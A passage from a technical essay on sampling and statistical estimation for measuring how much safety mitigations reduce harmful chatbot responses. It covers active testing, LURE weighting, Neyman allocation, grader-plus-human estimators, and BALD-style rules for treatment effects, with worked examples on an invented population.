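3. Draw one input at random, with probability proportional to its expected loss.
4. Get the true label, calculate the actual loss and give it a weight.
5. Retrain the surrogate with the new label if there is enough computing power, and repeat from step 2 until the budget runs out.

Without the weights, the estimate would usually be too high, because the inputs that the surrogate expects the model to get wrong tend to be harder than average. Ordinary reweighting needs an adjustment here because each draw removes an input from the pool and changes the probabilities for the next. Kossen and colleagues used LURE, the levelled unbiased risk estimator, from earlier work by Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth. It averages the losses after multiplying the mth one by:

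vₘ = 1 + [(N − M)/(N − m)] × [1/((N − m + 1)qₘ) − 1]

N is the size of the pool, M is the number of inputs the tester will label, and qₘ is the probability with which the tester drew the mth input. If all N − m + 1 remaining inputs were equally likely to be drawn, the second bracket is zero and the weight is 1, as in an ordinary average. The weight is also 1 if the tester labels the whole pool, because N − M is then zero. Near the start of a test on a large pool, an input that was twice as likely to be drawn as under a uniform random draw gets a weight of about half.

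If the surrogate predicted every loss perfectly, one label would be enough, because dividing a loss by a selection probability proportional to it always gives the same number. But the surrogate can predict yes-or-no harms only as probabilities, so selecting in proportion to expected loss can lose the entire advantage over random sampling. In the invented population with the mitigation off, this rule would draw 72% of the sample from the high-risk conversations. If the tester drew with replacement, the estimated harm rate would have exactly the same variance as with random sampling, because the few harms among ordinary conversations would carry so much weight. Selecting in proportion to the square root of the risk would cut the variance by 62%.

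*Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) recommends sampling in proportion to the root mean square loss that the surrogate predicts, which avoids this problem. For a yes-or-no harm, this is the square root of the predicted risk.

### Active testing of language models

Retraining a surrogate after every label takes too much compute for large language models. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) avoided this by using a language model with a few labelled examples in its prompt as the surrogate, and then leaving it unchanged. The surrogate can also be much smaller than the model under test. In one set-up, they used a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 to choose the inputs for testing a 70-billion-parameter version.

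The median reduction in squared error compared with random sampling was 32% on four text-classification tasks, with budgets of up to 400 labels. Squared error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of labels, so the same accuracy would take about a third fewer labels. Berrada and colleagues also devised a way to estimate the likely error from a single run, but their nominal 95% intervals contained the true error only 88% of the time.

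The method did badly in one case, when the larger Llama was both the surrogate and the tested model on a sentiment task. Berrada and colleagues traced this to wrong labels in the dataset. Presumably the surrogate made confident predictions for many of the mislabelled sentences, so each had a low probability of selection and a large weight if selected. Clinicians judging chatbot responses disagree often enough that the same problem could arise in a mitigation test.

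In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that LURE did no better than random sampling when models write out their answers instead of choosing a label. They attributed this to LURE's weights. If the surrogate is confident about a question that is hard for the tested model, the question is unlikely to be sampled but gets a large weight if it is.

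They returned to groups, which give every question in a group the same weight. A surrogate answers each question ten times, and the tester measures how much the answers vary in meaning. The tester puts questions on which all ten answers agree in one group and divides the rest into four groups by how much their answers vary. The tester then allocates labels in proportion to each group's size times its approximate standard deviation, which is estimated from how often the surrogate gives its most common answer.

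On four benchmarks, each with its own pair of models, this method needed 15% to 28% fewer labels than random sampling to reach the same accuracy, and 22.9% fewer on average. For GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it needed 22 labels instead of 30. Better estimates of the standard deviations would have helped little. In a separate comparison on one benchmark, the method's squared error averaged 83.7% of random sampling's, compared with 82.8% for an allocation based on the true standard deviations.

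The savings are probably modest because the outcomes on these exams are common. A question that a model gets wrong half the time has a standard deviation of 0.5, and one it gets wrong a fifth of the time has a standard deviation of 0.4. When standard deviations differ so little between groups, sampling the groups unevenly saves little. It can save more when harms are rare, as in the invented population with the 14-fold ratio.

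This method's settings, however, are poorly suited to rare harms. Liu and colleagues add 0.75 to every standard deviation to guard against errors in the surrogate. A yes-or-no outcome has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so no group can get more than 1.67 times as many labels per question as another. In the invented population, adding 0.75 would reduce the high-risk group's share of the sample from 12% to 1.3% and raise the number of conversations needed per arm from 100,000 to about 191,000.

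### Combining automatic labels with human ones

So far the predictions have only guided selection. They can also enter the estimate itself, which is useful when an automated grader can read every response but makes mistakes. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, use an estimate of this form:

estimate = (1/N) × Σ [fᵢ + sᵢ(yᵢ − fᵢ)/πᵢ]

Here fᵢ is the prediction for unit i and yᵢ is the human label. The tester averages the predictions over the whole pool, then adds a reweighted average of yᵢ − fᵢ from the labelled units. The predictions cancel in expectation, so the estimate is unbiased even if they are poor. This reduces to the earlier reweighted estimate when every prediction is zero, and to prediction-powered inference when all units have the same inclusion probability.

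Accurate predictions reduce the variance because human labels only have to correct the grader's errors, which vary less than the outcomes. The tester should therefore select units where the grader is most likely to be wrong. Zrnic and Candès tested the approach on data from opinion research, a census and protein studies, and report that it can use over 80% fewer labels than classical methods.

Ashouritaklimi and colleagues combine this idea with LURE. They estimate each loss using a predictor that needs little compute, centre these estimates so that they average zero over the pool, and subtract a multiple of them from the actual losses. If the LURE estimate and this correction have correlation ρ, choosing the best multiple scales the variance by 1 − ρ². A correlation of 0.9 would remove 81% of the variance.

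They tested the method on four numerical prediction tasks and two image-classification tasks, with 500 labels and 1,000 repetitions, but not on language models. It generally had lower error than LURE and random sampling. On the two image tasks, random sampling beat plain LURE, probably because the surrogate predicted the losses poorly. This result and those of Liu and colleagues suggest that giving every unit its own weight is risky when the surrogate is weak.

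Even automated graders cost something to run. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, work out how to divide a budget between a cheap rater and an expensive one. If the expensive rater labels a random fraction of the units, the best fraction is:

fraction = √[(c/C) × E/(V − E)]

Here c and C are the costs of a cheap and an expensive rating, E is the mean squared error of the cheap ratings, and V is the variance of the expensive ones. For example, if a grader costs a hundredth as much as a clinician and its mean squared error is a fifth of the variance of the clinician's ratings, the clinician should rate 5% of the responses. The test would cost about 29% as much as one that used only the clinician.

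If E is larger than V, the cheap rater does not help and the expensive rater should label everything. This is likely when harms are rare. Consider a grader that catches 80% of harms and wrongly flags one harmless response in a thousand. It is right about 99.9% of the time. But in the invented population with the mitigation off, its error rate of 0.114% exceeds the variance of the harm, 0.070%. Assuming that every response is harmless would produce fewer errors.

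The grader is still useful for choosing which responses people read. Suppose the tester can run it on as many responses as necessary, treats flagged and unflagged responses as separate groups, and applies Neyman allocation. Human judges would then need to read about 53,000 responses per arm. About 94% of these would be unflagged, because the harms the grader misses (140 per million responses with the mitigation off) are scattered among nearly a million harmless responses. Reading only the flagged responses would require much less reading, but it would miss a fifth of the prevented harms.

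Angelopoulos and colleagues derive a similar rule that gives each unit its own probability of being labelled by the expensive rater, proportional to the square root of the cheap rater's expected squared error. The expensive rater labels every unit whose expected error is above a certain level. They used a public dataset of chatbot comparisons to estimate how often GPT-4's responses beat Claude 2.1's. The expensive rater was a majority vote over ten judgements by a larger model, and the cheap one was a small model trained to predict those judgements. To estimate the win rate with a typical error of 5 percentage points, the method needed about 40% of the budget needed with the expensive rater alone.

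Most of that saving came from combining the two raters. Choosing which comparisons to send to the expensive rater added little, because the small model's uncertainty did not vary much between them. Choosing helped more when Angelopoulos and colleagues kept only the comparisons on which the small model was most and least certain. They set the rule for choosing using comparisons between other chatbots. The improvement was smaller when they set it using 200 fully labelled examples instead.

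### Measuring prevalence at Pinterest

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing platform Pinterest uses this kind of sampling every day to estimate prevalence, the share of all views that go to content violating a given policy. User reports are a poor substitute for this estimate, because users leave many harms unreported and prevalence at Pinterest correlates only weakly with confirmed reports.

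The system samples items with probabilities that depend on their views and on a risk score from Pinterest's safety models, typically weighting each item by its number of views times its score. Items with no score get the day's median score, so that new content can enter the sample. A language model then labels each sampled item, and the system reweights the results. The risk score is never used as a label, so if the safety models get worse, the estimate becomes less precise but not biased.

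Over a year of daily runs, using the risk score raised the share of violating items in the sample by factors of 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 in three policy areas, compared with sampling by views alone. These figures overstate the reduction in labels needed, because reweighting gives less weight to items that were more likely to be sampled. In the invented population with the mitigation off, Neyman allocation makes harms nine times as common in the sample but cuts the number of conversations needed by only a factor of 2.3.

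With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, Pinterest can compare two weekly averages and detect a change equal to 5.0% to 6.5% of the average prevalence in the three areas. The calculation assumes that errors on different days are independent, and Dobi and colleagues treat it as a best case. They keep the actual prevalence of violations confidential. The same sample can also be used to estimate prevalence by country and by part of the site, because the system records how each item's views divide among them.

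According to Dobi and colleagues, much of the day-to-day variation comes from how the language model interprets the policy and from shifts in what people post, so sampling error is often not the main problem. On test sets labelled by specialists, the model's accuracy was within about 3.2% of human reviewers' accuracy. They describe a correction for labelling errors, but prefer to leave the main metric uncorrected and monitor the error rates separately. Any false alarms therefore add to the reported prevalence, and labelling more content would not remove this error.

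### From an error rate to a difference

Most of this research estimates the error rate of a single model. Liu and colleagues say so, and *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) describes active testing as estimating the risk of a fixed model. The win rate between GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 is closer to a mitigation test, but the rater compares two responses directly instead of judging whether each is harmful.

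A tester could run a separate active test in each arm and subtract one harm rate from the other, but the difference can be imprecise even when both estimates are precise. In the invented population, if each estimate had a standard error of 5% of its own harm rate, the standard error of the difference would be 21% of the effect.

Selecting for a high error rate can also pick the wrong units. In a paired evaluation, a prompt that draws a harmful response every time in both arms has the highest possible loss, but the difference between the arms is always zero, so testing it again adds nothing. The surrogate should predict where the two arms will differ. For the output filter replayed on recorded responses, if a tester could be certain that the filter never prevents harm in ordinary conversations, they would need only about 385 high-risk pairs instead of 39,000 random ones, since both samples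 would contain about eight pairs that differ.

Testers rarely have that certainty, and a surrogate trained on the old system's failures predicts poorly which harms the mitigation will cause. Those harms may appear in conversations that the surrogate gives a low inclusion probability. The estimate would still be right on average, but each new harm would have a large weight. Testers can limit these weights by selecting a fixed part of the sample uniformly at random, as Ashouritaklimi and colleagues do by mixing a small uniform component into their selection probabilities.

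Unlike a harm rate, a difference in harm can be negative. Suppose a mitigation prevents harm in some conversations about medication and causes it in just as many others. The expected difference is zero, so a sampling rule based on the expected difference would skip these conversations, even though their outcomes vary widely. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues show that when losses can be negative, the probability of sampling an input should be proportional to the absolute value of its loss. When the tester can predict the losses only roughly, they can use the root mean square instead. For paired yes-or-no outcomes, this means sampling in proportion to the square root of the probability that the outcomes with and without the mitigation differ.

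With human users, the tester should select people first and then assign the mitigation at random, so that each person's inclusion probability is the same in both arms. Dobi and colleagues suggest a cheaper way to run such experiments on rare violations. Analysts would use a reweighted sample to estimate how often items with a given risk score break the rules, then apply those rates to the full logs of both arms. This produces much less noise, but it assumes that items with the same score break the rules equally often with the mitigation on or off.

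Automated graders raise the same problem. If a grader catches a fraction r of harms and wrongly flags a fraction f of harmless responses, and both fractions are the same in the two arms, the measured difference is r − f times the true one. The grader that catches 80% of harms and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless responses would measure a reduction of 0.016 percentage points instead of 0.02, which is easy to correct. But a mitigation often changes how responses are worded, for example by adding warnings, which could make the grader flag more of them. If its false-alarm rate rose from 0.10% to 0.12% with the mitigation on, the measured harm rate would rise even though the true rate had fallen. To detect this, the tester needs human labels from both arms, including labels for responses the grader did not flag.

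## The case for sampling where models disagree

Reweighting is designed to estimate the average effect and is less useful to a tester who wants to know whom the mitigation helps. In the invented population, Neyman allocation assigns 88% of the sample to ordinary conversations, although all of the benefit is in the other group.

Another approach is to train several models on the same results to predict the mitigation's effect, then test the units on which their predictions differ most. When the models disagree about a unit, the results so far fit several different answers, and testing that unit can rule some of them out. Testing a unit on which the models agree will probably add little.

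Sampling where models disagree targets uncertainty that more data can reduce, while Neyman allocation targets variable outcomes whether or not more data would make them predictable. Suppose a team has run one prompt 1,000 times and half of the responses were harmful. The outcomes vary as much as yes-or-no outcomes can, so Neyman allocation would sample prompts like this one heavily. But every model trained on those results would predict a risk near 50%, so the ensemble spread would be close to zero and the tester would sample other prompts instead.

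### How the loop works

The procedure has six steps:

1. Test a random pilot, recording for each unit whether the mitigation was on and whether harm occurred.
2. Train an ensemble, a set of models that each predict the chance of harm from a unit's features and from whether the mitigation is on.
3. For every untested unit, calculate each model's estimated reduction, which is its predicted harm rate with the mitigation off minus its predicted harm rate with it on.
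4. Rank the units by the variance of these estimates, which is the ensemble spread.
5. Test a batch of units from the top of the ranking.
6. Retrain the ensemble with the new results and repeat from step 3 until the budget runs out.

Suppose a pilot from the invented population contains 10,000 random conversations, half of them with the mitigation on, so each arm has about 50 high-risk conversations and 4,950 ordinary ones. Suppose also that the features separate the two groups and that the spread of the models' estimates equals the true standard error. The estimated reductions would then have a standard deviation of about 3.9 percentage points for high-risk conversations and 0.03 points for ordinary ones. The rule would therefore select high-risk conversations until all 10,000 in the population had been tested, for a total of about 20,000 tests including the pilot. The tester would then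 know the reduction among high-risk conversations to within about 0.8 points at 95% confidence. A random sample would have to include nearly all of the million conversations to be as precise.

The same test would provide very little information about the average effect. An uncertainty of 0.03 points per ordinary conversation adds up to about 280 harms across 990,000 conversations, more than the 200 that the mitigation prevents. Unlike Neyman allocation, ensemble spread ignores the size of each group. Choosing only the top-ranked units also biases a simple average of the results, as a later section explains.

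These figures are idealised. The pilot would contain only about six harms, and an ensemble trained on so few might not find the high-risk group at all.

### Measuring disagreement with BALD

The best-known rule of this kind is BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement), which Houlsby and colleagues proposed in 2011. For a yes-or-no outcome, it can be written as:

BALD = H(average prediction) − average of H(each model's prediction)

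H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For a yes-or-no outcome, it is 1 bit when the probability is 50% and zero when the probability is 0% or 100%. The first term is the total uncertainty about the outcome. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the tester knew which model was right, so the difference is the uncertainty that comes from not knowing which model is right.

If every model in an ensemble gives a prompt a 50% chance of drawing a harmful response, the total uncertainty is 1 bit, each model's own uncertainty is also 1 bit, and the BALD score is zero. If half of the models instead predict 1% for a second prompt and the other half predict 99%, the average prediction is still 50%, but each model's own uncertainty is only 0.08 bits, so the score is 0.92. A rule that picked prompts with average predictions near 50% would treat the two prompts alike.

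BALD scores the information in a single outcome. A mitigation's effect is the difference between two outcomes, which complicates the choice.

### Causal-BALD and the missing outcome

*Causal-BALD* (Jesson, Tigas and colleagues, 2021) adapted the rule to treatment effects. Its motivating example is a hospital whose records show which patients received a treatment, but which needs an expensive biopsy to learn each patient's outcome. The hospital can choose whom to biopsy but cannot change who was treated.

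Write μ(x, t) for a model's predicted outcome for a patient with features x who received treatment t, where t is 1 for treated patients and 0 for the others, and write t′ for the option that the patient did not receive. Each variance below is taken across the models in the ensemble:

τ-BALD = Var[μ(x, 1) − μ(x, 0)]

μ-BALD = Var[μ(x, t)]

ρ-BALD = Var[μ(x, 1) − μ(x, 0)] / Var[μ(x, t′)]

μρ-BALD = μ-BALD × ρ-BALD

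The first rule, τ-BALD, is the ensemble spread from step 4 of the loop. Jesson and colleagues argue that it is fundamentally flawed because nobody can observe the difference between the two outcomes for one patient. A biopsy shows only how the patient fared under the treatment actually received. If the spread is large because the models have no data on how similar patients fared under the other option, the biopsy hardly helps. This happens most often with kinds of patients who always or never received the treatment, so τ-BALD tends to use biopsies on patients whose results can never show the treatment's effect.

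The second rule, μ-BALD, uses only the uncertainty about the outcome that the biopsy would reveal. It avoids the least useful biopsies, but it can still pick patients whose other outcome is very uncertain. ρ-BALD divides the uncertainty about the effect before the biopsy by the uncertainty that would remain if the biopsy settled the patient's own expected outcome, which is the uncertainty about the other outcome. The published score is half the logarithm of this ratio, which gives the same ranking. The ratio can be high even when there was little uncertainty to begin with, so μρ-BALD multiplies it by the uncertainty about the outcome that the biopsy would reveal.

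The table shows how the rules differ for four invented patients. It assumes that the models' errors for the two options are uncorrelated, so the variance of the effect is the sum of the two variances.

| Patient | Variance, option received | Variance, other option | τ-BALD | μ-BALD | ρ-BALD | μρ-BALD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100 | 101 | 1 | 1.01 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 30 | 100 | 130 | 30 | 1.30 | 39 |
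| 3 | 25 | 4 | 29 | 25 | 7.25 | 181 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 7.25 | 1.8 |

Both τ-BALD and μ-BALD rank patient 2 first, whose effect would still have a variance of 100 after a biopsy. τ-BALD ranks patient 1 second, although a biopsy would reduce that patient's variance only from 101 to 100. ρ-BALD does not distinguish patient 3 from patient 4, even though the models have almost no uncertainty left about patient 4's effect. Only μρ-BALD clearly ranks patient 3 first, and a biopsy could cut that patient's variance from 29 to 4.

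Jesson and colleagues tested the rules on three datasets: an artificial one, a set of handwritten digits with artificial outcomes, and a standard benchmark based on a real trial of a programme for infants, also with artificial outcomes. The outcomes had to be artificial because measuring the error in the estimates requires knowing each true effect. μρ-BALD had lower error than random selection on all three datasets and was significantly better than μ-BALD on two. On the artificial dataset, random selection with 300 labels gave estimates that were accurate for common kinds of cases but less accurate for rarer ones. These experiments are now five years old, and none involved a language model.

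### When the tester can run both arms

The objection to τ-BALD does not apply to paired evaluation, because the tester sees both outcomes for every prompt. A large ensemble spread is therefore a reason to test a prompt. The tester does not need the more complicated rules, which address kinds of prompts that lack results from one arm.

The objection still applies to human users, because the tester sees only one outcome for each of them. But unlike Jesson and colleagues' hospital, testers can choose a user first and then assign the mitigation at random.

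Gao, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Budgeted Active Experimentation for Treatment Effect Estimation from Observational and Randomized Data*, prove that each randomised user provides an unbiased estimate of the effect for similar users. Suppose each user is equally likely to have the mitigation on or off. The tester records 2 for a harm with the mitigation off, −2 for a harm with it on, and 0 for no harm. For a user whose harm rate is 5% with the mitigation off and 3% with it on, the average recorded value is ½ × 5% × 2 − ½ × 3% × 2, or 2 percentage points, which is the true reduction. The estimate stays unbiased even if the tester chose the user because of earlier results, since the random assignment happens after the choice.

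One such record has a standard deviation of 40 percentage points, compared with 28 for a pair of freshly generated responses to a prompt with the same harm rates, so about two randomised users provide as much information as one pair. Judges read two responses either way, so the work is about the same. The objection is about how to choose among people who have already had one treatment or the other, and a tester who can randomise avoids its most serious part.

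### The size of an effect and its direction

Ranking by spread also assumes that the tester wants to know the size of the effect as exactly as possible. A developer who only has to decide where to turn the mitigation on needs to know its direction. Suppose that five models estimate the reduction in harm, in percentage points, for four invented kinds of conversation:

| Conversation | Estimated reductions | Mean | Ensemble spread (variance) | Probability of wrong sign |
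|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 2, 1, 0 | 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.06 |
| B | −10, 0, 10, 20, −5 | 3.0 | 116 | 0.39 |
| C | 20, 21, 19, 20, 20 | 20.0 | 0.40 | about 0 |
| D | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.31 |

Ranked by ensemble spread, B comes first by a wide margin, A and C tie for second, and D comes last. The tie is unhelpful because the mitigation obviously helps in C but may do almost nothing in A.

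The last column uses a formula from Sundin, Schulam and colleagues (2019), in *Active Learning for Decision-Making from Imbalanced Observational Data*, who wanted to choose the better of two treatments for a particular patient. They estimate the chance that a model is wrong about which treatment is better:

probability of wrong sign = Φ(−|mean| / standard deviation)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The probability is higher when the estimates are more spread out or their mean is closer to zero. For B, the mean is 3 and the standard deviation is 10.8, so the formula gives Φ(−0.28), or 0.39. D moves from last place to second because its mean is only half a standard deviation from zero. C drops to last place because every model predicts that the mitigation helps.

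D may not deserve second place. If the developer turns the mitigation on wherever the mean is positive, the expected extra harm from a wrong decision is about 3 percentage points for B but only 0.08 for D, using the same normal approximation. Determining the sign of an effect as small as D's could also use up the whole budget, as discussed in the later section on small effects. Still, the example shows that testers should decide how they will use the results before choosing a rule.

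Sundin and colleagues' full method goes beyond ranking units by this probability and selects the query expected to reduce it most for a chosen patient, even if that query is about someone else. In their experiments, each query is about what would have happened to a past patient under the other treatment, and a simulator or an expert supplies a rough answer. Their formula also includes the randomness of individual outcomes, while the table uses only the spread between models.

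They tried this on the infant benchmark, making 747 separate decisions with 100 training examples each. Their rule and an earlier one that also focused on the patient in question raised the share of correct decisions fastest, with a significant improvement after a single query. Ordinary uncertainty sampling did worse. In a simulation with yes-or-no adverse effects, it queried cases with a predicted risk near 50%, which were often unlike the patients whose treatment was being decided.

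The rule did less well as a baseline in Jesson and colleagues' experiments, but they had removed its access to the outcomes under the other treatment. Sundin and colleagues' original assumption that these outcomes are available is realistic for tests on prompts, because the tester can run the same prompt both with and without the mitigation.

### Aiming at the effect

Later work criticises BALD because it favours data that would help to pin down a model's parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, even though some of those parameters have little to do with a treatment's effect. In a mitigation test, for instance, a result might greatly improve the models' estimates of how often users mention medication in harmful conversations without showing whether the mitigation changes anything.

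Gao, Fawkes and Sejdinovic (2025), in *Causal-EPIG*, instead score each possible test by how much its outcome is expected to reveal about the effect in a target population:

score(x, t) = average over target units x* of I(y; τ(x*))

Here y is the outcome the test would reveal, τ(x*) is the effect for a unit with features x*, and I is mutual information, the expected reduction in one quantity's entropy from learning the other. The target population can differ from the pool. A team that can only test on last year's English-language conversations could make next year's expected traffic the target, and the rule would favour the old conversations that are most informative about the effect on that traffic.

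A second version of the score uses the pair of outcomes, with and without treatment, instead of the effect. It uses some of the budget to learn how common the outcome is in general, which does not directly help to estimate the effect but may make the model more reliable. Both versions beat standard rules in the paper's experiments. The better version depended on the type of model and the complexity of the data, so a tester would not know in advance which to use.

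Gao and Sejdinovic (2025), in *ActiveCQ*, make the related point that which units are most informative depends on the quantity the tester wants to estimate. They derive separate selection rules for the average effect, the effect in a subgroup, the effect among people who received a particular treatment, and the effect in a population that differs from the one sampled.

The best allocation can vary widely with what the tester wants to estimate. In the invented population, a tester estimating the average effect should take 12% of the sample from high-risk conversations. A tester who wants the effect for each group, and weights each group's squared error by the group's share of conversations, should take 58% from them. (Each group's allocation is then proportional to its standard deviation times the square root of its share, instead of the share itself.) A tester who cares only about the effect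 among high-risk conversations should sample only those. Each of these designs would be a poor choice for at least one of the other two purposes.

### Starting from existing logs

Most rules of this kind start with a pilot and use only data from the new tests. A company often also has years of logs, including results for people who had the mitigation. Comparing these people with everyone else gives a biased estimate of the mitigation's effect if, for example, cautious users were more likely to turn a warning on.

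*Observationally Informed Adaptive Causal Experimental Design* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes starting from the biased estimate in the logs and using the experiment to correct it. The true effect is that estimate plus a correction. Suppose a warning appears in the logs to cut harm by 5 points for new users and 3 points for regular ones, but users' own caution accounts for 2 of those points in each group. The true reductions are then 3 points and 1 point. An experiment that ignored the logs would have to estimate two effects, while one that started from them could be used to find both by estimating a single correction of −2.

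The paper proves that this approach needs less data when the correction varies more smoothly between users than the outcomes themselves do. One version of its rule chooses tests that help estimate the size of the effect, and another chooses tests that help determine its sign. Both did better than existing rules on artificial and partly artificial data. The main assumption is that the warning has the same effect in the experiment as it had in the logs. This could be false if the chatbot's underlying model has changed since the company collected the logs.

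### A large test on real data

The largest demonstration is in the ride-hailing study where Gao and colleagues proved the result about randomised users. The treatment was a free upgrade, and the outcome was whether the passenger completed the trip. The company had about 4.5 million records from normal operations, which were biased because its own rules decided who got an upgrade. It also had about 1.2 million orders from a period when it assigned upgrades at random.

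The researchers simulated an adaptive experiment using data from a completed one. They hid the outcomes of the randomised orders and used each selection rule to choose which outcomes to reveal. They then tested the resulting models on about 1.3 million later randomised orders.

Their rule combines three signals. The first is ensemble spread, which they estimated with little compute by running one network 15 times with different parts randomly switched off. The second is how much an order differs from the existing training data. The third is how one-sided past decisions were for similar orders, since the company's records contain little evidence about the effect of an upgrade on customers who always or never got one. They rank the orders by each signal, combine the ranks in a weighted sum and choose the orders with the highest totals.

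They measured success by how well each model ranked orders by the effect of an upgrade. To compute the score, they sorted the orders by predicted effect, added up the actual gain while moving down the list, and averaged the running total as a share of the final gain. A random ranking would score about 0.5.

| Model and selection | 10,000 units | 100,000 units | 500,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRCFR, random | 0.644 | 0.647 | 0.660 |
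| DRCFR, active | 0.654 | 0.660 | 0.664 |
| DESCN, random | 0.656 | 0.652 | 0.668 |
| DESCN, active | 0.666 | 0.671 | 0.666 |
| DragonNet, random | 0.650 | 0.674 | 0.670 |
| DragonNet, active | 0.663 | 0.667 | 0.673 |

For DRCFR, the model the company uses in production, 100,000 actively chosen orders did as well as 500,000 random ones, which Gao and colleagues describe as an 80% saving. The result looks less secure with the other two models. With DragonNet, random selection beat active selection at 100,000 units. Its score then fell to 0.648 at 300,000 before recovering, although more data should not make a model worse. The results table gives no margins of error, and a swing of that size suggests chance could account for much of the difference between the methods. Active selection probably does help, since it was ahead in most comparisons with small samples, but the 80% figure comes from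 one favourable comparison.

The study is also weak evidence for ensemble spread. Used alone with DRCFR, spread did not beat random selection at any of the five sample sizes. With 100,000 units, it scored 0.641, compared with 0.647 for random selection. The measure of one-sided past decisions did best alone, scoring 0.657. However, adding spread to the other two signals raised the score at that size from 0.654 to 0.660.

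A developer testing a new mitigation would lack the most useful signal in this study because there are no past decisions about who should receive the mitigation. The study better fits a mitigation that a platform has already applied to selected users, such as a warning shown only to accounts that a classifier flags.

Gao and colleagues also prove that if a population contains d groups with unrelated effects and the budget is B tests, no selection rule can in general make the typical error shrink faster than √(d/B). Halving the error therefore takes about four times as many tests. A good rule can still reduce the error for a given number of tests, which is useful when clinicians have to judge the outcomes.

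No published study seems to have tried BALD, Causal-BALD, Causal-EPIG or the sign-error rule on a mitigation for a language model. The existing evidence comes from simulations and from data on infants, handwritten digits and taxi upgrades, so the case for using these rules on chatbots rests on theory and analogy. A direct test would not be hard to run. A team could run several thousand prompts with and without a mitigation, hide the outcomes as the ride-hailing researchers did, and compare how quickly each rule recovers the known effects.

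### Batches of near-duplicates

Retraining after every result is slow, so testers usually choose units in batches. Picking the units with the highest individual scores can fill a batch with near-copies. Chatbot logs would be prone to this, since many users paste the same popular prompt. If conversation type B from the earlier example occurs 500 times in the pool, a batch of 100 could consist entirely of type B. Jesson and colleagues note that this method can do worse than random selection on datasets with a lot of repetition.

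BatchBALD reduces this duplication by scoring the batch as a whole, so a second copy of a prompt adds less to the score than the first. This takes a lot of computation. Jesson and colleagues instead draw the batch at random, giving higher-scoring units a greater chance of selection. They report that this is competitive with BatchBALD and needs much less computation. It also gives lower-scoring units some chance of selection, which makes reweighting easier.

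Some repetition is useful when outcomes are random. If the harm rate for type B is about 30% in both arms, one pair of responses gives very little information about the difference, and it would take about 36 pairs to halve the ensemble's variance of 116. A batch with a few dozen similar conversations may therefore be reasonable, but several hundred would usually be wasteful.

### Errors that every model shares

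A more serious objection is that models can agree and be wrong. An ensemble's members usually learn from the same data and features, so they tend to miss the same things. Suppose every model in the ensemble predicts almost no risk and no effect for the 2,000 high-risk conversations that the classifier missed in the earlier example. The ensemble spread would be close to zero, and the rule would never choose those conversations. Adding more models of the same kind would only make the mistaken agreement look stronger.

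Jesson and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem. If some unrecorded factor influenced both who received the treatment and how they fared, the estimates will be biased, and the bias will not show up in the models' uncertainty. They add that this can lead to worse performance for some groups than for others. Random assignment removes this bias in a mitigation test, but it does not give the models any features they are missing.

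One partial remedy is to build the ensemble from different kinds of models trained on different features, so that they are less likely to share a mistake. Another is to favour units unlike anything in the training data, as the ride-hailing study did. This would help if, for example, the pilot contained no conversations in Hindi, but it would not help find the 2,000 disguised conversations, which resemble the training data. The only dependable protection is to choose part of every batch at random and check whether harm turns up where the models agreed there was none. Supporters of the approach can easily accept this, since they need a random pilot anyway.

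### Uncertain cases and wrong labels

People may also find it hard to judge the units on which models disagree. Selecting ambiguous conversations could therefore produce more wrong labels than random sampling. The clinicians who graded responses for OpenAI often disagreed with one another, presumably more so in borderline cases.

In *Hard Cases, Bad Labels*, Uy (2026) tested this concern on three public datasets about breast tumours, banknotes and telescope signals. Using 20 to 120 labels and 100 repetitions, he compared random selection with uncertainty sampling, which picks the cases whose predicted probability is closest to 50%. With correct labels, uncertainty sampling raised accuracy, averaged over training, by 1.1 to 1.8 percentage points. Uy then flipped up to 30% of the labels, either completely at random or more often in difficult cases.

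On the tumour data, concentrating the errors in difficult cases reduced the advantage of uncertainty sampling by about 1 point more than random errors did, at most of the error rates tested. There was no such pattern on the other two datasets. On average, uncertainty sampling still beat random selection on all three, even with 30% of labels wrong. Uy also looked for evidence that errors in difficult cases do more damage than the same number of errors elsewhere, and found none. The main risk therefore seems to be collecting more errors. A tester can reduce that risk by having several people judge each uncertain case or by sending it to a specialist.

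Even with correct labels, the benefit depended on the measure. On the telescope data, uncertainty sampling raised average accuracy across the two classes by 1.1 percentage points. But when Uy capped false alarms at 1% of background cases, the model's detection rate for real signals was 3.2 percentage points lower than that of a model trained on random cases. A safety team that needs to catch harms without many false alarms would care more about the second figure.

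Uy's experiments used artificial errors and simple models, and his rule differs from ensemble spread. BALD should be less vulnerable than uncertainty sampling when judges split evenly on a kind of conversation. Models with enough examples will all learn to predict 50%, so BALD will stop choosing that kind of conversation, while uncertainty sampling would keep choosing it. BALD offers no such protection when judges consistently make the same mistake, because the models would learn the mistake and agree on it.

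## The case for sampling where harm is likely

Testers who sample by ensemble spread choose conversations whose outcomes their models cannot yet predict. A simpler rule is to test conversations where harm is likely, because a mitigation can only prevent harm that would otherwise have happened.

The harm rate without the mitigation therefore limits how much the mitigation can help. In the invented population, a mitigation could lower the harm rate by at most 0.02 percentage points in ordinary conversations and 5 points in high-risk ones. A mitigation that did nothing in high-risk conversations could prevent at most 198 of the 698 harms per million conversations, even if it worked perfectly everywhere else. Failure in the high-risk group is usually reason enough to drop the mitigation and try another.

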